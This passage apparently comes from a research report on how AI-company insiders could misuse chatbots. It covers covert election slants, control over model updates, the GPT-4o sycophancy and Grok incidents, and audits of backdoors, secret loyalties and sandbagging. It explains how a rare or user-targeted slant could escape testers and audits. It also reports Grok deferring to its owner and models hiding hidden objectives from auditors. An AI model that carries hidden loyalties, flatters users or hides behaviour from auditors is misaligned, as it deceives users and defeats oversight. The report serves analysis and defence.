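| Starting assumptions | 50 million | 10% | 2 | 100,000 | 0.13 |
| Two-thirds of the effect fades before the election | 50 million | 10% | 0.67 | 33,000 | 0.04 |
| Real users are a tenth as persuadable | 50 million | 10% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Wider political use | 100 million | 30% | 2 | 600,000 | 0.77 |
| Wider use and stronger persuasion | 100 million | 30% | 4 | 1,200,000 | 1.5 |

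The 100,000 changed votes in the starting case would be spread across the country. If chatbot use were the same everywhere, each state's margin would change by about 0.13 percentage points. That wouldn't have changed the result in either of the closest states in 2020, Georgia, which Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes (0.24 points), and Arizona, which he won by 10,457 (0.31 points). It would have changed the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush's 537-vote win gave him the presidency.

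With wider political use, the slant could have made Biden lose Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin in 2020, leaving the Electoral College tied. In 2024, even the largest effect in the table wouldn't have been enough to defeat Trump. He could have lost Wisconsin and Michigan and still won by holding Pennsylvania, where his margin was about 1.7 points.

A company could limit the slant to users in close states. This wouldn't change more votes there than a nationwide slant, which would reach the same users in those states, but it would reduce the number of people who might notice.

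### Rival chatbots and outside testers

If rival companies slanted their answers in opposite directions, the effects would partly cancel out, much like the two sides' campaign spending in 2026. How much would depend on how many users each side had. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* claims that people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined. If so, rivals would have little chance of offsetting a slant in ChatGPT. But the figure is OpenAI's own, and a count of separate apps may leave out much of the use of Meta AI in WhatsApp or Gemini in Google's search engine.

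A rival chatbot that gave neutral answers would help only people who used both products. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns, and campaigns can use AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to AI wouldn't make the contest between campaigns fair if one supplier decided which positions its models would argue for. A campaign that rented a persuasive model from an AI company would have to trust the company not to weaken the campaign's arguments.

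Outside testers have a fairly good chance of finding a large, constant slant. They can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare its answers with those of other models. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that researchers have used such tests to find a slight average lean to the left in most larger models. Users also quickly noticed when Grok's political answers changed in 2025. A lean like this may come from the training data, so it is not evidence of a plot.

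A slant that depends on who is asking would be much harder to find. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT by adding political opinions to its memory and custom instructions, then asking about unrelated topics. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred. A tester with a new account may therefore see different answers from a long-time user in Wisconsin, and the company can explain the difference as ordinary personalization. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, outsiders also have little insight into how companies choose a chatbot's settings or how often they change them. Testers could recruit real users to share their answers, but a slant that lasted only the final week of a campaign might be over before they had analyzed the results.

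A chatbot's slant would be less effective if users knew about it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had first read that it was politically biased. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-generated didn't reduce its effect. Users may therefore need a specific warning that a product is biased, which requires someone to discover the bias first.

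### Changing votes and seizing power

A company that openly supported a candidate would be doing what newspapers have long done, and that isn't a power grab. Secretly slanting its chatbot's answers to decide an election would be an illegitimate way to gain influence over a state, because voters can't allow for a bias they don't know about, but the company still wouldn't control the state.

The winning candidate could ignore the company, and might not know that it had helped. An insider could tell him and threaten to support his opponent next time, but that would give a president evidence of a plot and a strong reason to act on it. Congress and the courts could also still check the winner. The slant would be more useful to an insider who was a candidate himself, or to a president who already controlled the government and wanted help staying in power.

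An insider might gain more by slanting the advice officials receive, as the fictional company Apex AI does with its council, than by changing votes. There is some evidence that framing alone can influence a policy choice. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defense spending after talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those whose chatbot was neutral. But the participants were members of the public making a hypothetical decision. A real defense budget passes through hundreds of officials and legislators who argue with one another and have their own sources of information. The same slant might have much less effect on them unless most of them relied on the same chatbot.

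## Incident reports and audits: control over updates to deployed models

An insider who wanted to slant the advice officials get from a chatbot would have to change the model those officials already use. This is technically easy for most AI products, because the model runs on machines the provider controls and customers only send it requests. The provider can change the model overnight without changing how the product looks. Outsiders who steal a model have no customers to send an update to.

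### How a provider changes a model in use

An AI product consists of more than its weights. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, also count the prompts and databases that a model draws on as parts of the system, because these strongly influence what it can do. A provider can make at least five kinds of change:

- new weights, which replace the old version of the model with one that has had further training
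- a new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation
- new filters, which are separate programs that block some requests and replies
- new routing, which decides which of several models answers a request
- a cut-off, which ends a customer's access altogether

Changing the weights involves the most people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff update ChatGPT. They test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model. They train this model on examples of good answers, then have it write its own, score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model then goes through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

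Editing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model. One employee with the right permissions can do it in minutes, so an insider who wanted to change a model's behavior secretly would need fewer accomplices than for retraining.

Routing and access can matter as much as the model itself. In August 2025 the software that chooses a model for each ChatGPT request broke down for part of a day, and Altman said this made the new GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Two months earlier, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes coding software, said it got less than five days' notice.

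### Which customers can refuse a change

| Customer | Can it keep a fixed version? | Can it test a new version first? | Can the provider cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a chatbot app | No | No | Yes |
| Organization with a chatbot subscription | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Developer connecting through an API | Usually, until the provider retires it | Yes | Yes |
| Organization running its own copy of an open model | Yes | Yes | No |
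| Agency on an isolated classified network | Usually | Yes | Not remotely |

Developers can keep using a fixed version of a model, which they call "pinning". This protects them from unexpected changes, but they have to trust the provider not to change the pinned model, because they see only its answers and not its weights. The provider can also change the filters around the model and will eventually retire it, though Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Companies that test a new version before switching usually check whether it still does their work properly, but are unlikely to check whether it favors a particular person or group.

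An organization that downloads an open model has much more control. The developer can't alter or switch off that copy, and the organization can compare the file's digital fingerprint with a published one to confirm that nobody else has tampered with it. But this wouldn't help if the developer had built a secret loyalty into the model before publishing it.

Civilian agencies mostly use AI as a cloud service, so they receive the provider's changes, although security approvals may delay some of them. Classified networks are often cut off from the public internet, so someone has to approve each new version and bring it in. Whether Anthropic could still alter Claude once the military had it became an issue in their 2026 court fight. An insider couldn't secretly change a model already on an isolated network, but could put a secret loyalty into the next version before delivery. The agency would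 have to accept new versions occasionally to avoid falling behind.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users excessively and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

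OpenAI hadn't intended this. It had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on automated tests, and users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

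Over the weekend OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for about three days before the first correction and five before OpenAI fully removed it.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Outsiders could still investigate to some extent. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's published rules for its models forbid this kind of flattery. Such rules give outsiders a standard for checking a model's behavior.

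The update got past automated tests, expert testers and a user trial even though nobody was trying to hide the change. Someone who did want to hide a change might have a better chance of getting it through, especially if they could choose the tests. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release, but it can only do so if its staff notice them.

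### The unauthorized change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody deliberately changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Users quickly noticed and posted examples. The problem was over within a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

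In an explanation that VentureBeat published in full, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review. xAI didn't identify the person. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but there is no public evidence that he was involved. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

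This incident is good evidence about command, because it suggests that one employee, or a very small group, could change what a chatbot told users around the world about politics. It is less informative about redirection, since the change failed within hours mainly because it was so clumsy that Grok raised the subject whatever people asked about.

### Grok in July 2025

A worse incident followed less than two months later. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a separate software update activated outdated code that made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

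The update was active for 16 hours, according to xAI's account in Maginative (2025). The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and users of X complained publicly. xAI had promised its own round-the-clock monitoring in May, but according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company credited users with helping it identify the problem quickly. Publishing the system prompt had let outsiders see the July 4 change, but not the code around the prompt.

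On July 9 xAI released Grok 4. Within two days users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison tested this by asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel" (Willison 2025, *Grok*). The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration.

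Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt, although the behavior looked like loyalty to the company's owner. His best guess was that the model had inferred that Musk's views were relevant because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on July 15. Willison noted that day that xAI had added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis, not from Musk's stated beliefs. If the explanation is right, a model can come to defer to its owner without anyone instructing it to.

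Users could catch this because Grok displayed its searches. When another user asked the same question, Grok looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Someone comparing only the two answers would have seen that Grok was inconsistent, but not that it sometimes deferred to Musk.

### Why subtle changes are harder to notice

The companies corrected the faults in these cases within hours or days, which is reassuring about crude changes. But the cases became public because people noticed them, so we can't use them to estimate how many changes went unnoticed. Millions of users can see when a model flatters everyone or brings up South Africa in a conversation about software. If a model described one senator's proposals slightly less favorably than another's, each user would see little sign of a problem.

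Suppose that a model slants one answer in 10,000 and a tester asks it 1,000 suitable questions. The chance that the tester gets at least one slanted answer is:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.10, or about 10%

If a model slanted one answer in 10,000, a tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a slanted answer, and would still have to recognize it as more than an ordinary mistake. If the model gave a billion answers a week, it would slant 100,000 of them each week.

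However, a slant this rare wouldn't be much use for changing an election, because most of those 100,000 answers would go to people who weren't asking about anything important. A more frequent slant would be more effective but also easier to find. An insider could avoid this trade-off by slanting answers only for a few officials, where ordinary testers wouldn't see them, though colleagues with access to the software might find the rule that singled out the officials.

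### What audits can find

Auditors test a model more systematically than users do, and some can look inside it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a constant political bias fairly easy to detect, although people disagree about what counts as neutral. They expect backdoors to be harder to detect, because a backdoor makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances, which may not arise during a test. They expect that a model that schemed for one person in many different situations would be the hardest to detect. They thought models of the time couldn't do this but might be able to soon.

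In 2024 the paper *Sleeper Agents*, led by researchers at Anthropic, showed that a backdoor could survive safety training. Some of the same researchers soon found that a simple check of the models' internal activity could expose these backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026) say in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that it is unclear whether this check would also work on a model whose makers had prepared for it.

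In a 2025 Anthropic test of auditors, researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and other teams tried to find it with different amounts of access to the model. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that examined the model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. This suggests that a customer who can only talk to a model is badly placed to audit it.

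A larger test gave less encouraging results for examining a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country. An AI auditor then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58%, more than any method of examining the model's internals achieved. The gains mostly disappeared on the models the researchers had made hardest to audit.

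The results also depended heavily on which behavior the auditor was looking for. It easily found flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation. A loyalty that appears only when certain subjects come up is harder to find. A real auditor would also have to decide which of ten guesses to believe. But the AI auditor was a fairly small model working alone, and a government or company could use better models for longer.

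Human auditors have also struggled to identify models that hide their abilities. In a 2025 exercise, a team that included the UK AI Security Institute judged only one of five models correctly, and then two of five with better tools (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is the closest to the secret loyalty that Forethought warns about. They gave open models of three sizes, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, a hidden loyalty to one politician that appeared only in certain conversations. Auditors then questioned the models in five standard ways. They found nothing when they didn't know who the politician was, even if they knew what kind of conversation would bring out the loyalty. When they knew the politician's identity, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, and several methods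 never did.

An auditor worried about an AI company's insiders would have a short list of possible beneficiaries, starting with the chief executive. Even a 10% success rate could then be useful, because an auditor who asked 30 times could expect about three successes. The same questioning produced no confirmed false alarms on unmodified models. But the success rate fell to 3% or less when the loyalty came from a smaller share of the training data. In longer automated audits, ordinary models also sometimes gave answers that looked loyal, so an auditor could accuse an innocent company.

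Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations that an AI checker rated most suspicious did promote it. When the share was about 3%, one of the three rated most suspicious did. These numbers are very small, but a single real example would be enough to start an investigation.

However, customers and outside auditors seldom see a company's training data, and the people who control that data may be the ones auditors and customers need to check. Banerjee and Aarne share Forethought's worry about senior leaders' special access and add that these leaders may influence internal reviews. An audit of the public product may also miss models that the company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues note that these models may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the released versions, and that outsiders know very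 little about them.

### Suppliers and switching costs

An insider who controls updates has more influence if many people depend on the model and can't easily stop using it. In an Ernst & Young survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and in Census Bureau surveys in 2026, about a fifth of American firms said they used it. But "use" covers everything from correcting an email to running a payment system, so neither figure measures how many organizations would struggle without AI.

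Military contracts are an even rougher guide. The potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, and the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. These figures are old, and potential value includes money the department may never spend.

Customers can currently choose among at least three companies whose best models perform similarly: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, *Up the Stack*, 2026). Developers who rent only the raw model can switch easily, because existing tools can send the same request to any supplier. Open models are also good enough for a growing share of tasks. If an insider made a company's model noticeably worse or more biased, the company would soon lose these developers.

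Narayanan and Kapur expect this to change because selling interchangeable models is a poor business. They estimate that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure. To recover this over five years with a net profit margin of 5%, AI companies would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion, the higher of which is about a quarter of the world's current GDP. The companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to sell products that are hard for customers to switch away from.

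Some of these products accumulate information about the customer, such as past conversations, documents and records of how teams work. Others are sold on multi-year contracts or bundled with office software the customer already has. Employees may also forget how to work without AI or become attached to a particular model. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back.

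The most extreme case is a "digital worker" that belongs to a team and learns things nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur describe Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company. They write that such a worker might effectively be impossible to fire unless customers can take what it has learned with them.

Their essay forecasts profits and doesn't measure how many customers are already locked in. They also identify factors that could prevent lock-in. Large buyers often insist on being able to move their data before they sign, much of that data sits in other companies' systems, and common technical standards could make AI agents easier to replace. Governments can also insist on the right to move their data, and the Pentagon has already shown that it will drop a supplier.

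They observe that customers often can't tell how good an AI's work was on writing and matters of judgment, even afterwards, and so rely on the supplier's reputation. A minister who can't judge whether a briefing is good probably can't tell whether it is slightly slanted either, and would have no reason to switch suppliers even if switching were easy.

### From an update to an action

Controlling what the model tells an official gives an insider much less power than controlling the official would, because even a customer who can't leave decides what to do with the model's answers. The official may ignore slanted advice or ask a colleague, and the persuasion experiments suggest that any effect on his opinions would usually be small and mostly fade.

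Agents leave less room for human judgment, because one that can send messages, approve payments or change software could act on a hidden instruction before anybody reviews the action. The insider could do only what the agency had given the agent permission to do, so an agent that manages access to a ministry's computers could be much more useful to him than one that books travel.

A bad update could also keep causing harm after the provider withdrew it, through software the model had already written. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case, set in 2028, in which a compromised coding agent adds subtle security flaws to the programs it writes for banks, military contractors and government agencies. Its maker finds out nine months later, but restoring the old model doesn't repair those programs. Nobody can tell which are safe, so their owners have to rewrite years of work. An insider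 who knew about flaws like these could disrupt a government's computers, but would still need officials, police and soldiers to follow orders.

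## Case history: Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

For about four months in 2025, Elon Musk worked in the White House while running the frontier AI company xAI, as well as SpaceX and Tesla. He led President Trump's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Within weeks, people he had brought in could read government payment data and the Social Security records of nearly everyone in the country. DOGE is the best available case of an AI company insider gaining access to the inner workings of a government, though it was not a power grab in the sense used here, because an elected president had set it up openly.

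### Musk's official and unofficial authority

Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It wasn't a real department, because only Congress can create one. The order turned an existing White House technology office into the US DOGE Service, added a temporary organization that would end on July 4, 2026, and told agencies to form their own DOGE teams. Agency heads also had to give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to *DOGE* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency.

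Musk joined as a special government employee, a category for temporary experts who may work up to 130 days a year. In February 2025 a White House official told a federal court that Musk was a senior adviser to the president, didn't work for the DOGE Service and had no formal authority to make government decisions. Two days later, Trump said in a speech that he had put Musk in charge of DOGE.

The difference mattered in court because the Constitution requires a formal appointment, often with the Senate's approval, for anyone who exercises significant federal authority, but not for an adviser. Staff of the foreign aid agency USAID, which DOGE helped to dismantle, sued, arguing that Musk had made decisions without the authority to make them. Judge Theodore Chuang agreed in March 2025 that he probably had, but an appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later. In early 2026 Chuang ordered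 Musk to testify. The government objected that a senior adviser to the president was too high-ranking to question, and Chuang answered that the case concerned Musk's separate role as head of DOGE, according to Law & Crime's *Judge says Trump admin officials must answer questions under oath*. The appeals court temporarily blocked the testimony, as WMAR's *Appeals court again rebuffs Maryland judge's crusade against Elon Musk & DOGE* reported. A year after the events, the courts still hadn't settled how much authority Musk had used.

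An incident in February 2025 gives some idea of the limits of Musk's power. More than 2 million federal employees got an email asking them to list five things they had done that week, and Musk wrote on X that he would treat silence as a resignation. The heads of the FBI and several departments, all Trump appointees, told their staff not to answer. The government's personnel office then said that replying was voluntary. In March Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, decided whom to dismiss.

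### Treasury payments

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments in the 2025 fiscal year, worth over $6 trillion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). In January 2025 David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted giving DOGE access to the payment systems. The department put him on leave, and he retired.

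GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) describes the access two DOGE employees then had to the bureau's systems. Court filings identify them as Tom Krause, a software executive, and Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer who had worked at Musk's companies. Krause had no account of his own, but he could have the bureau's staff open any payment system and show him whatever he asked for. The logs don't link these searches to him, so the bureau can't list everything he saw. Elez got direct access to three systems within two weeks of his appointment. He could view, copy and print data, and read a copy of some of the source code.

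For about a day, Elez could also change or delete data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to certify payments. GAO found that he received this access by mistake. The request had been revised several times, and the administrator misread what the bureau had approved. Elez first opened the system's database on February 5, four days after the bureau fixed the error. Neither audit found that he had altered anything, but he did email a spreadsheet of payment information to another agency without approval or proper encryption.

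The audits differ in tone partly because they covered different things. The Treasury Office of Inspector General reviewed the bureau's controls for all kinds of users and found them generally adequate. GAO concentrated on DOGE and found that the bureau had fully applied only five of 14 security controls. Elez hadn't signed the bureau's rules or finished his security training when he got access.

He resigned on February 6, and the bureau removed his access the same day. Two days later, a federal judge in New York temporarily barred political appointees and special government employees from the payment systems. Another judge kept restrictions on DOGE in place, then relaxed them in the spring after the Treasury vetted and trained DOGE's staff.

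### Social Security records

Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left in February 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to data. Trump replaced her with Leland Dudek, a much more junior official who had been helping DOGE. DOGE's team then got access to the Numident, a database of everyone who has had a Social Security number. An appeals judge found that DOGE had more access than all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025).

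Labor unions sued, and on March 20, 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander ordered the Social Security Administration to cut off DOGE's access to its data. The Supreme Court restored that access in June while the case went on. In April 2026 the Fourth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, threw out Hollander's injunction. According to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount*, it held that the unions hadn't shown a need for emergency protection, since a court could later award money or order DOGE to delete the data. Neither higher court decided whether DOGE's access was lawful.

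By then the government had admitted, in a notice of corrections, that some of what it told Hollander was wrong. The notice is attached to a letter from the unions' lawyer (Swift, 2026). Two whistleblowers had made further claims. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Luhby and Sneed, 2026) reports that Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer until August 2025, complained about a copy of the Numident in the cloud. The Washington Post's *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data* describes an anonymous whistleblower's complaint about a former DOGE engineer.

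| Event or claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE staff shared data through Cloudflare, an outside server, for ten days in March 2025 | Government notice | Admitted; the agency doesn't know what they shared or whether it is still there |
| A DOGE employee emailed a file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in Steve Davis, a DOGE adviser and longtime Musk executive | Government notice | Admitted; the agency thinks it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people but can't open it |
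| A DOGE employee searched personal data four days after Hollander's order | Government notice | Admitted |
| A DOGE employee signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states | Government notice | Admitted; the agency had seen no evidence that he shared its data |
| DOGE put a copy of the Numident on a cloud server without proper security or tracking | Borges | Allegation; the agency denied it |
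| A former DOGE engineer told colleagues he had two Social Security databases and planned to use them at his new job | Anonymous whistleblower | Allegation; his lawyer denied it, and the agency's inspector general began to investigate |

Borges complained about a copy in the agency's own cloud account, not about Cloudflare, so the notice doesn't prove his claim. But it shows that the agency had trouble seeing what DOGE was doing. The employee sent the signed voter agreement on March 24, 2025, but the agency didn't learn of it until November, during an unrelated review. The agency referred the matter to the office that investigates illegal political activity by federal employees.

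The appeals court called the government's admissions "alarming". Judge Hollander allowed the unions to demand evidence from the government (Law & Crime, *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*). In June 2026 she refused to reverse that decision (Dreid, 2026, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*). Also in 2026, a nonprofit sued the Social Security Administration for ignoring its requests for DOGE records, including messages that mention thumb drives (FedScoop, *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*).

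### Personnel data and other agencies

The Office of Personnel Management keeps records on millions of current and former federal employees. In January 2025 Reuters reported that Musk's aides there had locked career officials out of some of its computer systems. In June a judge in New York found that the office had broken the law and bypassed its own security practices, and ordered it to restrict DOGE's access. In August the Fourth Circuit ruled the other way in a separate case over data at the office, the Treasury and the Department of Education. A proposed class action by federal employees was still going ahead in 2026, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

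The most alarming allegation concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, including some against Musk's companies. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on the board's computer systems, said that DOGE staff had got powerful accounts in March and that a large amount of data had then left the network. The board denied that DOGE had had access. GAO found no evidence that DOGE used the board's systems, but it checked only April 16 to July 25, 2025, so its finding neither supports nor refutes Berulis's allegation about March.

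GAO also spent 18 months auditing six other agencies. Four of them reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but wouldn't provide enough information to show what the teams could do with them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't say which systems their teams could use. One agency's lawyer disputed GAO's right to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. MeriTalk's *GAO* reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called the audit a "fishing expedition". The bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission said they had found no security incidents involving DOGE, but they wouldn't let GAO see the records it needed to verify this.

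### Grok and conflicts of interest

Federal employees, even temporary ones, commit a crime if they work personally and substantially on a government matter that affects their financial interests. The White House said in February 2025 that Musk would step aside from any matter where he had a conflict. This left much of the judgment about what counted as a conflict to him, and his financial disclosure was confidential.

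Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid. The SEC, one of the agencies that gave DOGE access, had sued Musk six days before the inauguration for disclosing his Twitter shares late. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had authority over payment services like the one X was planning. Neither fact shows that DOGE staff looked up information for Musk.

GAO couldn't work out who had been responsible for ethics in DOGE's early months, according to Business Today's *DOGE under scrutiny*. It had records for 64 DOGE staff, less than a third of the more than 200 people it identified as having worked with DOGE. Among those staff, 38 had filed financial disclosures and 49 had completed ethics training. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) also reported that GAO couldn't verify whether everyone had taken the required steps.

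In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that DOGE was using a customized version of Grok to analyze government data. Two of them said that DOGE staff had also encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department hadn't approved it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. Reuters couldn't establish what data DOGE had put into Grok or whether Musk was involved.

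Whether xAI received any of this data would depend on how DOGE ran Grok. If staff used xAI's own servers, the company would have received whatever they typed or uploaded. A copy of the model running on government machines wouldn't necessarily have sent anything back to xAI. In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Elez, by then working elsewhere in government, had accidentally published a key that gave access to dozens of xAI's models. This suggests that someone with access to sensitive databases was also using xAI's systems, but not that he had moved data between them. None of the audits and court filings described above established a transfer of government data to xAI, but they dealt with the agencies' systems and did not examine xAI's.

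xAI did get official business after Musk had left. Besides its Pentagon contract, it had been close to a deal to supply Grok to civilian agencies when the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025. *Wired* reported that officials dropped xAI from the planned offering, and that the White House then told them to put it back as soon as possible. If so, xAI's sales to civilian agencies still depended on the president's staff.

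### The quarrel with Trump

Musk's time in government ended on May 30, 2025, when his 130 days ran out. He had begun to criticize Trump's main tax and spending bill, and on June 3 he called it a "disgusting abomination". By then, Trump had withdrawn the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk's, to run NASA.

Musk and Trump fell out publicly on June 5. Musk, who had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, claimed Trump would have lost without him. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American craft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, so without it NASA would have had to rely on Russia for crew flights. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on X advised him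 to cool off. Tesla's shares fell about 14% that day. A week later, Musk wrote that some of his posts had gone too far.

Trump didn't carry out his threat either. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that NASA and the Pentagon couldn't do without most of them. SpaceX, in turn, would have lost one of its main customers by grounding Dragon. So each man could do serious damage to the other, but only by harming something he needed himself.

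The government's need for rockets protected SpaceX's contracts, but it didn't give Musk any say over what the government did. Congress passed the bill a month later, and his plan for a new political party failed. He needed Trump more urgently than Trump needed him. A president can dismiss an adviser or turn regulators against the adviser's companies fairly quickly, while Musk's strongest threat, to stop flying the spacecraft, would have set much of the government against him if he had carried it out. The two had reconciled by the end of 2025, and Musk then spent heavily for Republicans in the 2026 midterms.

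### What remained of DOGE

People Musk had brought in stayed in government after he left. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) reports that key members of the DOGE team at Social Security moved into permanent jobs, including some of the top technology posts. The head of the government's personnel office told Reuters in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. It officially closed as scheduled on July 4, 2026. But the order didn't abolish the wider DOGE Service, and GAO noted that its staff and the agency teams could continue.

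GAO also found that $110 billion of DOGE's claimed savings rested on incorrect or unsupported figures, according to CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims*. For instance, DOGE took credit for ending 264 leases, but the government was already ending 108 of them before DOGE existed. DOGE had access to the government's records but evidently didn't understand how to run the government.

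### Weak barriers or borrowed power?

This case can be read as evidence that the barriers around sensitive government systems are weak. A few loyal people got into the payment systems in less than three weeks, past safeguards that officials had assumed would work. Courts intervened, but the Supreme Court allowed access to the most sensitive database to resume before anyone had ruled on whether that access was legal. When one employee made a secret agreement about voter data, his agency took about eight months to find out.

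On the other reading, the barriers opened because the president told officials to open them. Lebryk and King both resisted, and they were gone within weeks because their superiors backed DOGE. An AI executive without a president's support couldn't have had either of them replaced. When Trump's own appointees refused to cooperate over the five-things email, Musk couldn't make them. Neither xAI's model nor its computing power got DOGE into any of these systems. Musk's money and fame, along with engineers from his companies, helped him win and use Trump's support, but Trump could still withdraw it.

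The second reading better explains how DOGE got in. It implies that an insider is less likely to succeed when acting against a president, but not when working with a president or deceiving him. A president's backing can also protect people who misuse their access. The anonymous whistleblower claimed that the engineer expected a pardon if his plan turned out to be illegal.

DOGE's access also did not end entirely when Musk lost the president's backing. Musk lost his position, but many of his recruits kept theirs because the agencies had hired them. They now officially reported to other people, which made them less useful to Musk if they obeyed those superiors and more useful if they were still secretly loyal to him, though no evidence has emerged that any were. Copied data is harder to take back than access, because an agency can cancel a password in minutes but can't recall a copy it doesn't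 know about. Someone who had kept a copy of the Numident would still have it after losing the president's support, although it wouldn't let them pay a soldier or cancel anyone's benefits.

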